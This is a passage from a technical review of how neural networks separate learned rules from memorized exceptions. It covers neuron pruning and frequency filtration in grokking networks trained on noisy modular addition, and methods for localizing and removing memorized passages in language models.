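$$\text{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_r|\tilde w_r|^4}{\left(\sum_r|\tilde w_r|^2\right)^2}$$

Each frequency's share is its squared strength divided by the total of all the squared strengths, and the IPR is the sum of the squares of these shares. A pure cosine has a share of 1 at one frequency, so its IPR is $1^2=1$. A mixture of two equally strong waves has an IPR of $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. Random weights have shares scattered over 49 frequencies, from 0 to 48. Equal shares would give an IPR of 1/49, or about 0.02, but the shares are uneven, which roughly doubles it to 0.04.

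These values assume a one-sided transform, which lists each frequency once. A two-sided transform lists both $r$ and $97-r$, which are the same wave when sampled at whole numbers. This splits a cosine's share in half, so a perfect cosine scores only 0.5 and random weights about 0.02. Doshi and colleagues don't specify which they used. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which defines the score in the same way, gives Gromov's solution an IPR of 1, which requires the one-sided version. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of neurons much, but anyone reusing a cut-off needs to know which version it assumes.

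Doshi and colleagues score a neuron by averaging the IPR of its three lists. The formula for the solution requires the three waves to have the same frequency and phases that add up, but the score measures neither. A neuron with three perfect waves whose phases don't add up would therefore score 1 and contribute nothing useful to the vote. In practice, strongly periodic neurons seem to satisfy both conditions, at least in the ReLU networks with label noise that *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined. The IPR also doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so a neuron whose weights have shrunk almost to zero can have any score.

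### Removing neurons from each end

For the main experiment, Doshi and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 pairs, without regularization. They replaced the labels of 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, with random numbers. After 2,000 training steps, the network reproduced close to 100% of the training labels, including the random ones, and gave the correct sum for close to 100% of the test pairs.

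The IPR scores of the network's neurons formed two separate peaks, one low and one high. This suggests that some neurons memorize and others compute the rule, since a network that used every neuron for both would more likely produce a single peak in between. The researchers also plotted the network's scores for all 97 answers on a few mislabelled pairs. Each time, the false label and the true sum stood out, with the false label scoring higher. The network was still computing the true sum for those pairs, but another part of its computation raised the score of the false label above it.

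They then deleted neurons one at a time in order of IPR. When they started from the lowest score, accuracy on the mislabelled pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on the clean training pairs and the test pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off at around 65%, the share of training pairs with clean labels. When they started from the highest score, accuracy on the test pairs and the clean training pairs fell, while the network kept reproducing the false labels for longer.

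Running the deletions in both directions addresses a problem that the image experiments left open. A smaller margin for the false labels can't explain the second run, in which accuracy on the clean labels fell first. It is also hard to argue that the search was biased toward neurons important for the false labels, because the IPR depends only on the weights and not on which pairs were mislabelled.

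In the second run, removing the periodic neurons made the network lose the clean training pairs earlier than the mislabelled ones, although it had trained on both equally often. If it had stored the clean pairs individually, they should have survived about as well as the false labels did. The network therefore seems to have relied on the rule for the pairs that the rule gets right, and to have stored mainly the exceptions.

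Doshi and colleagues write that removing the memorizing neurons leads to perfect generalization, but the test accuracy was already near 100%, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning makes a network much better at the task. In terms of the four accuracies, the result is close to perfect removal. A harder case would be a network that had learned the rule but performed badly on the test pairs because memorization had too much influence on its output. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that deleting neurons in such networks helps much less than frequency filtration, which keeps only the strongest wave in each neuron.

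The low-IPR neurons also do more than memorize. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score, but the loss depends on all 97 scores. When Doshi and colleagues pruned neurons starting from the lowest IPR, the test loss went up and down instead of steadily improving as the memories disappeared. They attribute this to low-IPR neurons also cancelling some of the leftover random-phase terms in Gromov's solution. Deleting one of these neurons therefore removes some interference from the false labels but adds some from the leftover terms. With 500 neurons, these terms are too small to change the winning answer, which is why the accuracies don't show the same ups and downs.

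A wide network can lose a larger share of its neurons than a narrow one and still generalize. Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment at widths from 500 to 10,000, with a little regularization and 40 runs at each width, and counted how many neurons had to remain for the network to keep generalizing. The number grew more slowly than the width. We would expect this if the neurons' outputs combine like votes, because once there are enough periodic neurons for the random terms to cancel, adding more is nearly redundant.

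### Six outcomes of training

Whether a network both learns the rule and memorizes examples depends on how many pairs it trains on, how many are mislabelled, and how strong the regularization is. Doshi and colleagues varied the share of pairs used for training from 10% to 90% and the share mislabelled from 0% to 90%, and sorted the trained networks into what they call phases. The cut-offs below are for training with 35% of pairs mislabelled.

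| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 90% or more | 90% or more | Little or no regularization |
| Partial inversion | 90% or more | 70% to 90% | Moderate regularization, or plenty of data |
| Full inversion | 90% or more | Below 70% | Stronger regularization |
| Memorization | Below 90% | 90% or more | Too little data, or too many false labels |
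| Forgetting | Below 90% | Below 90% | Extreme weight decay |
| Confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Extreme dropout |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. It happens because a true sum for a mislabelled pair counts as an error in training accuracy. (The cut-offs work less well when there are few false labels. Below 15%, the ranges for coexistence and full inversion overlap, and a network that had ignored every false label could qualify for both.)

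Forgetting and confusion look the same at the end of training, but a confused network never learned the task. A network in the forgetting phase learned the rule without fitting the false labels, then lost everything it had learned as its weights kept shrinking towards zero. Doshi and colleagues saw forgetting only in networks that had already grokked and that used a squared activation and an optimizer that adapts its step sizes. They suggest that near the rule-based solution, the gradients that should rebuild the weights depend on a high power of the weights, and so fade faster than the shrinkage does.

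Pruning can reveal memorized labels that training accuracy does not show. In the partial inversion phase, removing the neurons with the highest IPR raised accuracy on the mislabelled pairs, measured against their false labels. The network had already stored those labels in its weights, but the rule had overridden them. In the full inversion phase, the same procedure produced only a small increase near the end, so the network had memorized very little.

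### What regularization does to memorizing neurons

Doshi and colleagues tested three common forms of regularization. All three could make the network ignore false labels, but they left different sets of neurons in it.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keeps pushing it back up. With the learning rate used here, a setting of 5 shrinks each weight by 5% per step in the standard version of the method. At that setting the network was in partial inversion, at 15 it was in full inversion, and at 20 it forgot everything. As weight decay increased, the peak at low IPR scores shrank and the peak at high scores grew, and at 15 the low-IPR neurons had almost disappeared. Stronger weight decay also let the network learn the rule from fewer pairs.

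Doshi and colleagues describe this as turning memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Their histograms can't quite show that, because they compare separately trained networks and don't follow any neuron through training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) followed the neurons in a 2,000-neuron network trained on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, with 10% of the labels randomized. Most neurons shrank to almost nothing, and the few that grew were strongly periodic. The push that made them grow came almost entirely from the pairs whose labels weren't randomized. In that network, at least, weight decay seems to shrink the neurons that the rule doesn't support rather than convert them into generalizing ones.

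Increasing weight decay changed the networks in the same order in both experiments, but the networks behaved differently without it. With no weight decay, the network of Wang and colleagues fitted every training label and got almost none of the test pairs right. A small amount made it both generalize and memorize, five times as much made it stop fitting the false labels, and ten times as much prevented it from learning. The network of Doshi and colleagues could already generalize with no weight decay. One likely reason for the difference is the loss function. Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Doshi and colleagues used squared error in most of their experiments, and found that networks trained with cross-entropy needed much more regularization to cope with false labels.

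With regularization, a network can learn the false labels and later drop them. Doshi and colleagues found that the network first groks, reaching high accuracy on both training and test pairs, and that training accuracy then falls abruptly to about the fraction of labels that are clean. Baldock and colleagues saw the opposite order in image networks. Wang and colleagues found that early in training, the loss fell faster on mislabelled pairs than on clean ones. Their explanation is specific to modular addition. For a fixed $m$, all the true sums are different, so clean pairs that share a number never share a label. Mislabelled pairs that share a number sometimes have the same label by chance, and these pairs reinforce each other early on. So the order in which a network learns its labels does not reliably show which of them it has memorized.

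Dropout switches off a random set of neurons at each training step. If the network relies on a few particular neurons to reproduce a false label, it will fail whenever one of them is off. The rule is less vulnerable because, with 500 neurons and 49 frequencies, there are about ten neurons for each frequency, and losing one or two hardly changes the output. Dropout therefore favors the rule, and the IPR scores shifted upwards much as they did with weight decay. If dropout is too strong, too few neurons are left at each step to store the false labels or to compute the sum.

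BatchNorm (batch normalization) works differently. It rescales each neuron's output to a standard average and spread over a small batch of examples, then multiplies it by a factor that the network learns. Doshi and colleagues placed it after the squaring step and trained on 65% of the pairs, with 20% mislabelled. The IPR scores barely differed from those of a network without BatchNorm, and the low-IPR neurons remained even when the network ignored the false labels. But the learned factors were strongly correlated with IPR. They were small for the memorizing neurons and large for the periodic ones, so training had reduced the memorizing neurons' output without removing them.

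Some of this effect may come from the small batches rather than BatchNorm itself, since Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches encouraged inversion even in networks without normalization. LayerNorm, another normalization method, was also associated with more inversion, but they found no similar pattern in its multipliers. Still, the BatchNorm result shows that IPR scores alone can mislead. Two networks with almost identical IPR histograms can differ in whether they reproduce their false labels, because the histogram doesn't measure how strongly each neuron contributes.

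### A transformer and a deeper network

Gromov's formula applies to a network with one hidden layer and a squared activation. For other networks, Doshi and colleagues proposed a looser version, in which the input layer turns the numbers into waves and the later layers do the trigonometry in a way that depends on the architecture. If so, the IPR of the input weights should still rise when a network generalizes. They tested this prediction on a one-layer transformer and a three-layer ReLU network.

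The prediction mostly held. In both networks, more weight decay led to less memorization of false labels and higher IPR scores in the input layer. The effects of dropout and BatchNorm did not carry over. Dropout mainly confused the networks and BatchNorm only produced coexistence, so full inversion required weight decay. When the three-layer network trained on more than 30% of the pairs, with at least 10% of them mislabelled, using dropout to switch off as few as 5% of its neurons at a time stopped it from fitting the training set. The researchers say they don't fully understand why. With BatchNorm, this network's high-IPR neurons tended to be near the output rather than the input, contrary to what the hypothesis would suggest.

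This is weaker evidence than the pruning runs, which all used the two-layer network. It shows that periodic input weights and resistance to false labels increase together under weight decay, but not that deleting a transformer's non-periodic neurons would remove the false labels it memorized and keep the rule. The later layers of these networks could easily mix the memorized labels with the rule.

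The method also depends on knowing what the rule looks like in the weights. Even a switch from addition to multiplication makes the ordinary IPR unreliable. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* shows that networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 learn waves, but the waves appear only when the numbers from 1 to 96 are ordered as successive powers of a suitable number such as 5 (1, 5, 25, 28 and so on). In that order, multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their positions. A researcher who took the Fourier transform in the usual order would see irregular weights and could mistake the neurons that compute the rule for memorizing ones.

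No such reordering is known for photographs. Doshi and colleagues also trained a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST digits with false labels. Weight decay again made the network ignore the false labels, while dropout lowered both training and test accuracy. They left open how to measure which of the network's neurons were generalizing.

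## When the rule and the exceptions share neurons

The networks that Liu and Lu studied had fitted so many false labels that they often got new sums wrong, whereas the network that Doshi and colleagues studied gave the correct sum for nearly all the test pairs even before pruning. Deleting neurons helped Liu and Lu's networks only a little. Removing part of every neuron's weights helped far more, even with 80% of the training labels wrong, which suggests that many neurons contribute to both the rule and the exceptions.

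### Selecting neurons from both ends

The task was addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs. Liu and Lu used half of them for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Their networks had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 ReLU neurons. At the highest noise level, about 5,100 of the 6,400 training pairs had a false label, drawn at random from the 112 wrong answers. The rule is still learnable because each training pair has a 20% chance of having the right label and only a 0.7% chance of having any particular wrong one.

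After training, they looked for one group of neurons that computes the rule and another that stores the false labels:

1. Give every neuron a score and rank the neurons from highest to lowest.
2. Keep only the top neuron, then the top two, and so on, and measure accuracy on the validation pairs each time. The group with the highest accuracy is the rule group.
3. Starting from the bottom of the ranking, keep the lowest neuron, then the lowest two, and so on, until the group reproduces a chosen share of the false labels. This is the memorization group.

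One of the scores was the IPR, computed from the output weights alone (Doshi and colleagues averaged it over all three lists of weights). The other, neuron strength, doesn't assume that the rule consists of waves. For a neuron $k$ with input weights $U_k$ and $V_k$, output weights $W_k$ and activation function $\phi$, it is

$$\text{Str}_k=\max_q|W_{qk}|\;\phi\!\left(\max_m|U_{km}|+\max_n|V_{kn}|\right)$$

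A neuron's strength is an upper limit on how much it can add to the score of any answer. If a ReLU neuron's largest input weights are 0.5 and 0.4 and its largest output weight is 0.3, its strength is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.27.

The strength formula does not favor periodic neurons, but on addition and subtraction the strong neurons were mostly the periodic ones, and strength and IPR worked about equally well. On multiplication, where the waves appear only after the numbers are reordered, selecting neurons by strength brought a noticeable improvement, but selecting them by IPR did not.

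In wide enough networks, the rule group and the memorization group had no neurons in common. The rule group also shrank as the share of false labels grew. This looks like the division of labor that Doshi and colleagues found. But the rule group was only somewhat more accurate than the full network at modular addition on the test pairs, and the improvement was clearest when there were few false labels.

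### Frequency filtration

Liu and Lu then kept every neuron and removed part of its weights. Their method, frequency filtration, treats each neuron as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of its 113 output weights and find the strongest frequency, say 20.
2. Keep only the wave with frequency 20 in the output weights, and discard the rest.
3. Keep only the wave with frequency 20 in each of the two lists of input weights, even if another frequency is stronger there.
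4. Collect the discarded remainders of the three lists in a second neuron.

The result is two networks, each as wide as the original. One is made of the strongest waves and the other of the remainders. Each neuron in the first network has six learned numbers besides its frequency (a strength and a phase for each of three waves) instead of 339 weights, so it has little room to store arbitrary exceptions.

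With 80% of the training labels wrong, the network made from the strongest waves reached near-perfect test accuracy. The network made from the remainders still reproduced most of the false labels and did badly on the test pairs. The original network had therefore learned how to add correctly, but the irregular parts of its weights interfered with the correct answers. Filtration also raised test accuracy in networks trained without false labels, so it must remove other interference too.

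The filter seems to uncover the rule instead of supplying it, even though it forces every neuron into the single-frequency form of Gromov's solution. It doesn't set the phases, which must also add up for a neuron to help. Liu and Lu found that the phases approximately did add up, though less closely as the noise increased. In networks with at least 513 neurons, every frequency was also the strongest in at least one neuron.

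They also tested the trained networks without filtering anything, by swapping the activation function and leaving the weights alone. Replacements included the square and a reversed ReLU, which turns positive sums into zero and passes on negative ones with the sign flipped. Test accuracy stayed the same or rose, while accuracy on the false labels fell. Unlike irregular weights, the wave-shaped weights have a symmetry that lets the rule survive the reversal. Flipping the sign of a wave shifts it by half a turn, and two half turns, one for each input wave, make a full turn, so the phases still add up.

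The filter relies on a neuron's three lists sharing a frequency, and Wang and colleagues explain how this happens. They describe the main forces on the weights during training through conditional statistics of the training data. In modular addition, these statistics amount to shifting a list of weights by some number of places, with the end wrapping round to the start. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others.

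This doesn't explain why the waves survive so many false labels. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*, Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson suggest that label noise at first slows the growth of a two-layer network's input weights but largely preserves their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another. If this also holds for modular addition, a neuron's input weights could keep their wave pattern while false labels slow their growth.

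### Separate groups, shared storage

Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread over the whole network and intertwined with memorization, although their own selection procedure found two groups with no neurons in common. Both findings can be true because the procedure tests only whether a group of neurons is enough for a job, not whether the group does anything else or whether neurons outside it also contribute.

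Two comparisons show that the groups aren't exclusive. Filtering the rule group made it more accurate, so its neurons must have contained irregular parts that interfered with the rule. Filtering the full network worked much better than filtering the rule group, so the neurons outside the group must have contained useful parts of the rule.

A made-up example shows why deleting neurons achieves so little in this case. Suppose a network has 500 strong neurons that each add 1 point to the correct answer and 500 weak ones that each add 0.3, and the irregular part of every neuron adds or subtracts about 10 points at random on a new pair. The correct answer gets 650 points, and the random parts typically add up to about 316, a ratio of 2.1. Deleting the weak neurons lowers the correct answer's points to 500 and the random total to about 224, so the ratio rises only to 2.2. Filtration removes the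 random parts while keeping all 650 points for the correct answer.

A neuron with a low IPR can still carry a useful wave. If a quarter of its squared weight is in one wave and the rest is spread evenly over the other frequencies, its IPR is about 0.07, not far above that of random weights. The network that Doshi and colleagues pruned could do without such neurons because its periodic ones already scored the correct answers well above the others. Their two peaks and the diffuse rule of Liu and Lu may therefore differ mostly in degree, although the networks also had different activation functions and losses.

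### Restricted and excluded loss

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues had earlier removed frequencies from a network's outputs to find out when it learns the rule. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, with no false labels. The finished network relied on only five frequencies. The researchers computed its scores for every answer on all 12,769 pairs, rewrote the scores as a sum of waves, and defined two measures.

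Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only a constant and the waves at the five key frequencies that depend on the sum of the two numbers. It is low if the rule alone gives the right answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can still produce the training answers without the rule. Using excluded loss this way assumes that memorized answers are spread over many frequencies, so that removing five barely affects them.

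In the first 1,400 epochs, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was memorizing. From then until about epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, which means that the network was building the rule, even though the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The test loss fell only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers. In the finished network, removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

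So a rule hidden behind memorized answers is a normal stage of grokking, at least in this network. With clean labels the stage ends, because the rule gives the same training answers as the memories and needs smaller weights. When labels are false, the network needs the memories to reproduce them, which may be why the rule was still hidden in Liu and Lu's networks after 200,000 epochs.

Keeping only a few frequencies works better on some tasks than on others. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that for modular subtraction, the loss was significantly worse when only the key frequencies were kept, so some of the other frequencies still mattered. Liu and Lu didn't have this problem with subtraction, perhaps because they kept each neuron's strongest frequency, which preserves many different frequencies across the network.

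They also tried a simpler filter on a transformer trained on modular addition with false labels, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final layer. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, and accuracy on the clean training pairs fell from 100% to 98.1%. The transformer still reproduced 36.8% of the false labels, down from 100%. This improvement is well short of the result in two-layer networks. The filter doesn't change the earlier layers, which may hold some of the exceptions.

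### Extracting the rule from networks that fail

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* goes beyond filtration by replacing all the weights with ideal waves. The networks had 256 ReLU neurons and trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with up to 30% of the labels wrong. For each neuron, the method finds the strongest frequency in one list of input weights and the phase of the strongest wave in each of the neuron's three lists of weights. It then builds a new neuron from waves of equal size with that frequency and those phases. The input waves are square, jumping between two values, because the trained networks' input weights nearly had that shape.

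The table shows the average percent accuracy over 15 training runs on pairs that were not in the training data. The last column shows the accuracy after applying the same extraction to an earlier copy of each network, saved when the network first fitted 99% of its training labels. Before extraction, these copies got at most 0.1% of the unseen pairs right.

| Labels wrong | Trained network | After extraction | Extraction from early copy |
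|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98 | 99.9 | 85.2 |
| 5% | 92.7 | 99.8 | 84.9 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 99.5 | 84.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 98.5 | 78.0 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 95.8 | 67.6 |

With 30% of the labels wrong, the trained network scored below the roughly 1% expected from guessing. Yet ideal waves built from its frequencies and phases gave the right answer for nearly every pair. Waves built the same way from random weights were right only about 1% of the time, so the ideal waves do not supply the rule by themselves.

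The extraction still helps the network, because it counts every neuron equally. With the learned sizes and biases instead, accuracy barely changed for the finished networks but fell to between 37% and 63% for the early copies. So early in training, the phases were largely in place but the sizes were not. Saying that the early networks could already add would be an overstatement, because much of the early result comes from the researcher's correction.

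### What the frequency methods need to know

Filtration and extraction work because researchers already know that waves solve modular addition, and even small errors in this knowledge matter. When *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* applied its extraction to networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 0.8%. The tanh neurons were also periodic, but their phases added up only to within half a turn. Someone judging by the extracted network alone would have concluded that a nearly perfect network had learned nothing.

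Liu and Lu point out a second limit, that the outputs of the two filtered networks do not add up to the original's output. Suppose that for a certain pair, the wave part of a ReLU neuron's input is 3 and the remainder is −2. The original neuron outputs 3 − 2 = 1, but the two filtered neurons output 3 and 0, for a total of 3. The output weights are also split, so the sum leaves out the combinations of one part's input with the other part's output weights. It is therefore wrong to attribute a certain percentage of the original network's answer to the rule and the rest to memory.

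Two other ways of splitting the network do not have this problem. A two-layer network's scores are a sum over its neurons plus a fixed bias for each answer, so splitting it into groups of whole neurons is exact as long as the biases are counted once. Nanda and colleagues split the output scores, which is also exact because the scores are a sum of waves, but this doesn't show where in the weights each wave comes from.

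### Wrong answers that use the steps of the rule

In a deeper network, a memorized answer can build on an intermediate result, which isn't possible in a network with one hidden layer because no hidden neuron receives another's output. Du and colleagues studied the transformer that memorized wrong sums such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 and found that its memorized wrong answers depend partly on the steps it uses to work out correct ones.

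The clearest test used a second task, with questions about invented people such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In the training data, Drew is Adam's mentor and has a crush on Helen. To answer a new question of this kind, the network has to identify the intermediate person first, here Drew. Du and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on these facts and 6,400 questions, and in their main experiments they gave 5% of the questions a random person's name as the answer. A network could memorize such an answer from the words of the question alone, without identifying the intermediate person.

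To test whether the network uses the mentor to recall memorized wrong answers, the researchers removed information about the mentor from the network's intermediate outputs. They trained a simple linear classifier to recognize the mentor from a layer's outputs, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier was right less than 10% of the time. Then they let the network continue from the altered outputs. As controls, they removed a random direction and the average direction for all mentors. Removing the mentor substantially lowered the probability of the memorized wrong answer, especially at layer 2, but it lowered the probability of the correct answer to new questions more. So the network seems to use the mentor as one of its cues for recalling the wrong name.

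They also traced which connections between parts of the network mattered for each kind of answer, and found that most of the connections needed for correct answers were also needed for memorized ones. This evidence is weaker, because the tracing uses a gradient approximation and because both kinds of question have to pass through the same network from input to output, which makes some overlap inevitable.

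### Exceptions without a single key

Du and colleagues next tested whether the network stores a wrong answer like an entry in a lookup table, which can't be retrieved if any part of its key is missing. They ablated attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another, by making each token attend only to itself.

In the network trained on questions about people, four attention heads mattered most. One attended to the person's name, two to the first relation ("mentor") and one to the second ("crush"). Switching off the name head, the second-relation head, or both first-relation heads (which did the same job) greatly weakened the network's support for correct answers to new questions, but had less effect on memorized answers.

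In the addition network, the researchers looked at the first digit of the answer. Two of the important heads attended to the thousands digits and two to the hundreds digits. Switching off the thousands heads badly damaged correct sums and did less harm to memorized ones. The memorized sums suffered about as much when the hundreds heads were switched off instead, but the correct ones were only slightly affected. This makes sense for a sum like 3536 + 4028. Its thousands digits, 3 and 4, almost determine the true first digit, but many other sums share them, so the network needs more digits to recognize this particular sum.

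Du and colleagues call this distributed encoding because the memorized answer draws on many input tokens and intermediate results. Their findings are strong evidence against a single look-up that needs an exact match, but they don't rule out a set of overlapping look-ups, each using part of the question, because these would also fail gradually.

The network could also still add the numbers whose false sums it had memorized. Each false sum differed from the true sum in every digit, but when the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network produced the remaining correct digits almost perfectly. So a wrong first digit is enough to switch the whole answer to the false sum.

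Deleting neurons is a poor way to remove exceptions of this kind. The neuron that mattered most for 3536 + 4028 also responds to ordinary sums, and setting it to zero would remove that response too. Du and colleagues avoided this damage by restoring neurons' earlier outputs, but that required a copy of the network saved after it had learned to add but before it memorized the errors.

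## Removing memorized passages from language models

A false sum or image label contradicts a rule the network has also learned, but a memorized passage usually contradicts nothing. Any good model of English would assign reasonable probability to many of the words in a memorized mailing address or novel opening, and training on the passage only made them much more probable. A model that forgets the passage therefore has no true answer to give instead, and it will still get some of the tokens right because it could have predicted them without seeing the passage.

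After trying to remove a memorized passage, researchers usually measure how much of it the model still produces, how much of other memorized passages it still produces, and its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens.

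Most of these experiments remove neurons from the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. For an input $h$, the output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{FF}(h)=\sum_i a_i(h)\,v_i$$

The activation $a_i(h)$ is a number that measures how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the input. The neuron multiplies its output vector $v_i$, a fixed list of weights, by this activation and adds the result to the model's running internal state. Switching off a neuron means setting $a_i$ to zero. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, has 6,400 of these neurons in each of its 48 layers.

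### Planting a sentence and deleting a passage

Several methods are meant to find the neurons that store a memorized passage, but when a model memorized the passage in ordinary training, nobody knows which neurons those are. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used two tests to get around this problem.

In the injection test, researchers make a model memorize a sentence using neurons they have chosen, so they know where the memory is stored. They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of the neurons at random across all layers and trained only the output vectors of those neurons, freezing every other weight, until the model had memorized the sentence. A localization method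 then had to identify the changed neurons. Its score is recall, the share of the changed neurons that it finds.

The deletion test uses passages that the models memorized in ordinary training. A method ranks the neurons by their importance for one passage, and the researchers switch off the top 0.1% or 0.5% in every layer except the lowest. They supply the correct text up to each point in the passage and count how often the model's first choice for the next token is right. They also measure this accuracy on the other memorized passages, and they repeat the test with equal numbers of random neurons switched off. These are two of the comparisons that Maini and colleagues did not report for mislabelled images.

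Chang and colleagues compared five methods:

- Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the passage rises.
- Activations ranks neurons by how strongly they respond while the model processes the passage.
- Integrated gradients raises a neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and adds up the gradient along the way.
- Slimming multiplies each neuron's output by an adjustable factor. It trains these factors to keep the loss on the passage low while pushing as many of them as possible towards zero, and the neurons that keep a large factor count as important.
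- Hard Concrete works like Slimming, but its factors behave like gates that end up almost fully open or shut.

All five methods did much better than chance on the injection test. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons, the top 0.5% chosen by Hard Concrete included more than 80% of those neurons in three of the four models. But this selection contained five times as many neurons as stored the sentence, so at least 80% of the selected neurons were unrelated and would be deleted along with it.

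The table shows how many percentage points token accuracy dropped in the deletion test with 0.5% of neurons switched off. Chang and colleagues did not report Zero-Out for the larger model.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia-6.9B, target passage | Pythia-6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
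| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The neurons clearly matter for the target passage, since removing random ones had almost no effect. This is better evidence of localization than the removal counts for images, which a small margin could explain. Zero-Out did worse than the two methods that learn factors for all neurons together, even though it directly measures the effect of each removal. Like the tests that reset one layer at a time, it misses parts that can compensate for each other.

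### Neurons that several passages share

The methods were much less successful at preserving other memorized passages. In Pythia-6.9B, raising the share of neurons removed by Hard Concrete from 0.1% to 0.5% roughly doubled the damage to the target passage, from 29.2 to 57.7 points, but nearly quadrupled the damage to other memorized passages, from 3.8 to 14.7 points. The additional neurons were therefore less specific to the target than the first ones. Perplexity on random text rose by only about 0.5, so many of these neurons matter for reciting several passages but not much for ordinary text.

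Removing the neurons for one mailing address from GPT-2 XL also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and removing those for a literary quotation damaged its recall of other quotations, whether from poems, Shakespeare or the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous quotations from several such works, so the model may have learned them together. They don't determine whether Hard Concrete fails to pick out the right neurons or whether the model uses the same neurons for related passages. The injection test can't answer this question because each model in it has only one injected sentence.

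The memories were also spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, switching off about 300 neurons across 47 layers erased much more of a passage than switching off 300 in a single layer. The only exception was the lowest layer tested, where switching off neurons also badly damaged other passages.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) offers one way to keep memorized text from sharing neurons with the rest of what a model learns, which is to give that text its own neurons during training. In a model that has already been trained, the sharing limits what deleting neurons can achieve.

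### Are passages separate from general language ability?

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found that changing a tiny share of the weights was enough to stop a model from reciting a paragraph. They studied a small model, GPT-Neo 125M, and 13,450 paragraphs from its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of each paragraph, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 442 of them.

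For each of 50 memorized paragraphs, they adjusted the weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$-\mathcal{L}(x^{M};\theta)+D_{\text{KL}}(x^{N};\theta,\theta_0)$$

The first term rewards a high loss on the memorized paragraph $x^M$. The second penalizes changes from the predictions that the original weights $\theta_0$ gave for a batch of other paragraphs $x^N$. The researchers took ten training steps and allowed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients to change. Restricting the changes this way made the model forget more of the memorized paragraphs, and disturbed the others less, than changing all the weights did. Changing a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work.

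One attention head near the bottom of the network stood out for its large gradients on memorized paragraphs, and it attended mostly to rare words. Rare words also seem to trigger recitation. In one prompt, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a model rebuilds memorized text largely with its general language ability. They took saved copies of Pythia models and continued their training in two versions, identical except that one version's data included some new passages. This is a leave-one-out comparison like Feldman's, which is affordable here because it needs only a short stretch of training. Three of their results support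 the conclusion:

- Copies saved later in the original training, which were better at predicting text in general, memorized longer stretches of the new passages.
- The models mostly memorized less of a passage when its tokens were in random order. If they stored passages under some unique cue, scrambled text should have been at least as easy to store, since its word sequences are very unusual.
- Many tokens in a memorized passage didn't depend on the prompt that started the recitation. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at one prompt token with its state on random text and checked whether the next memorized token changed. The share of tokens that depended on the prompt fell as the recitation went on.

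The evidence about the prompt is the weakest of the three. Someone who knows a poem by heart can recall the third line from the second without thinking of the title, and a model could do the same. The test changes the prompt but not the memorized words the model has already produced, so a token can look like ordinary language use when it depends on a memorized link to the words just before it.

Huang and colleagues also found that models memorize very few passages after seeing them once. After training once on a passage, in a batch of 128, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it. They also examined passages that the model could reproduce despite apparently having seen them very rarely. These were filled-in templates, close variants of common texts, number sequences and other text that the model could complete without having memorized it word for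 word.

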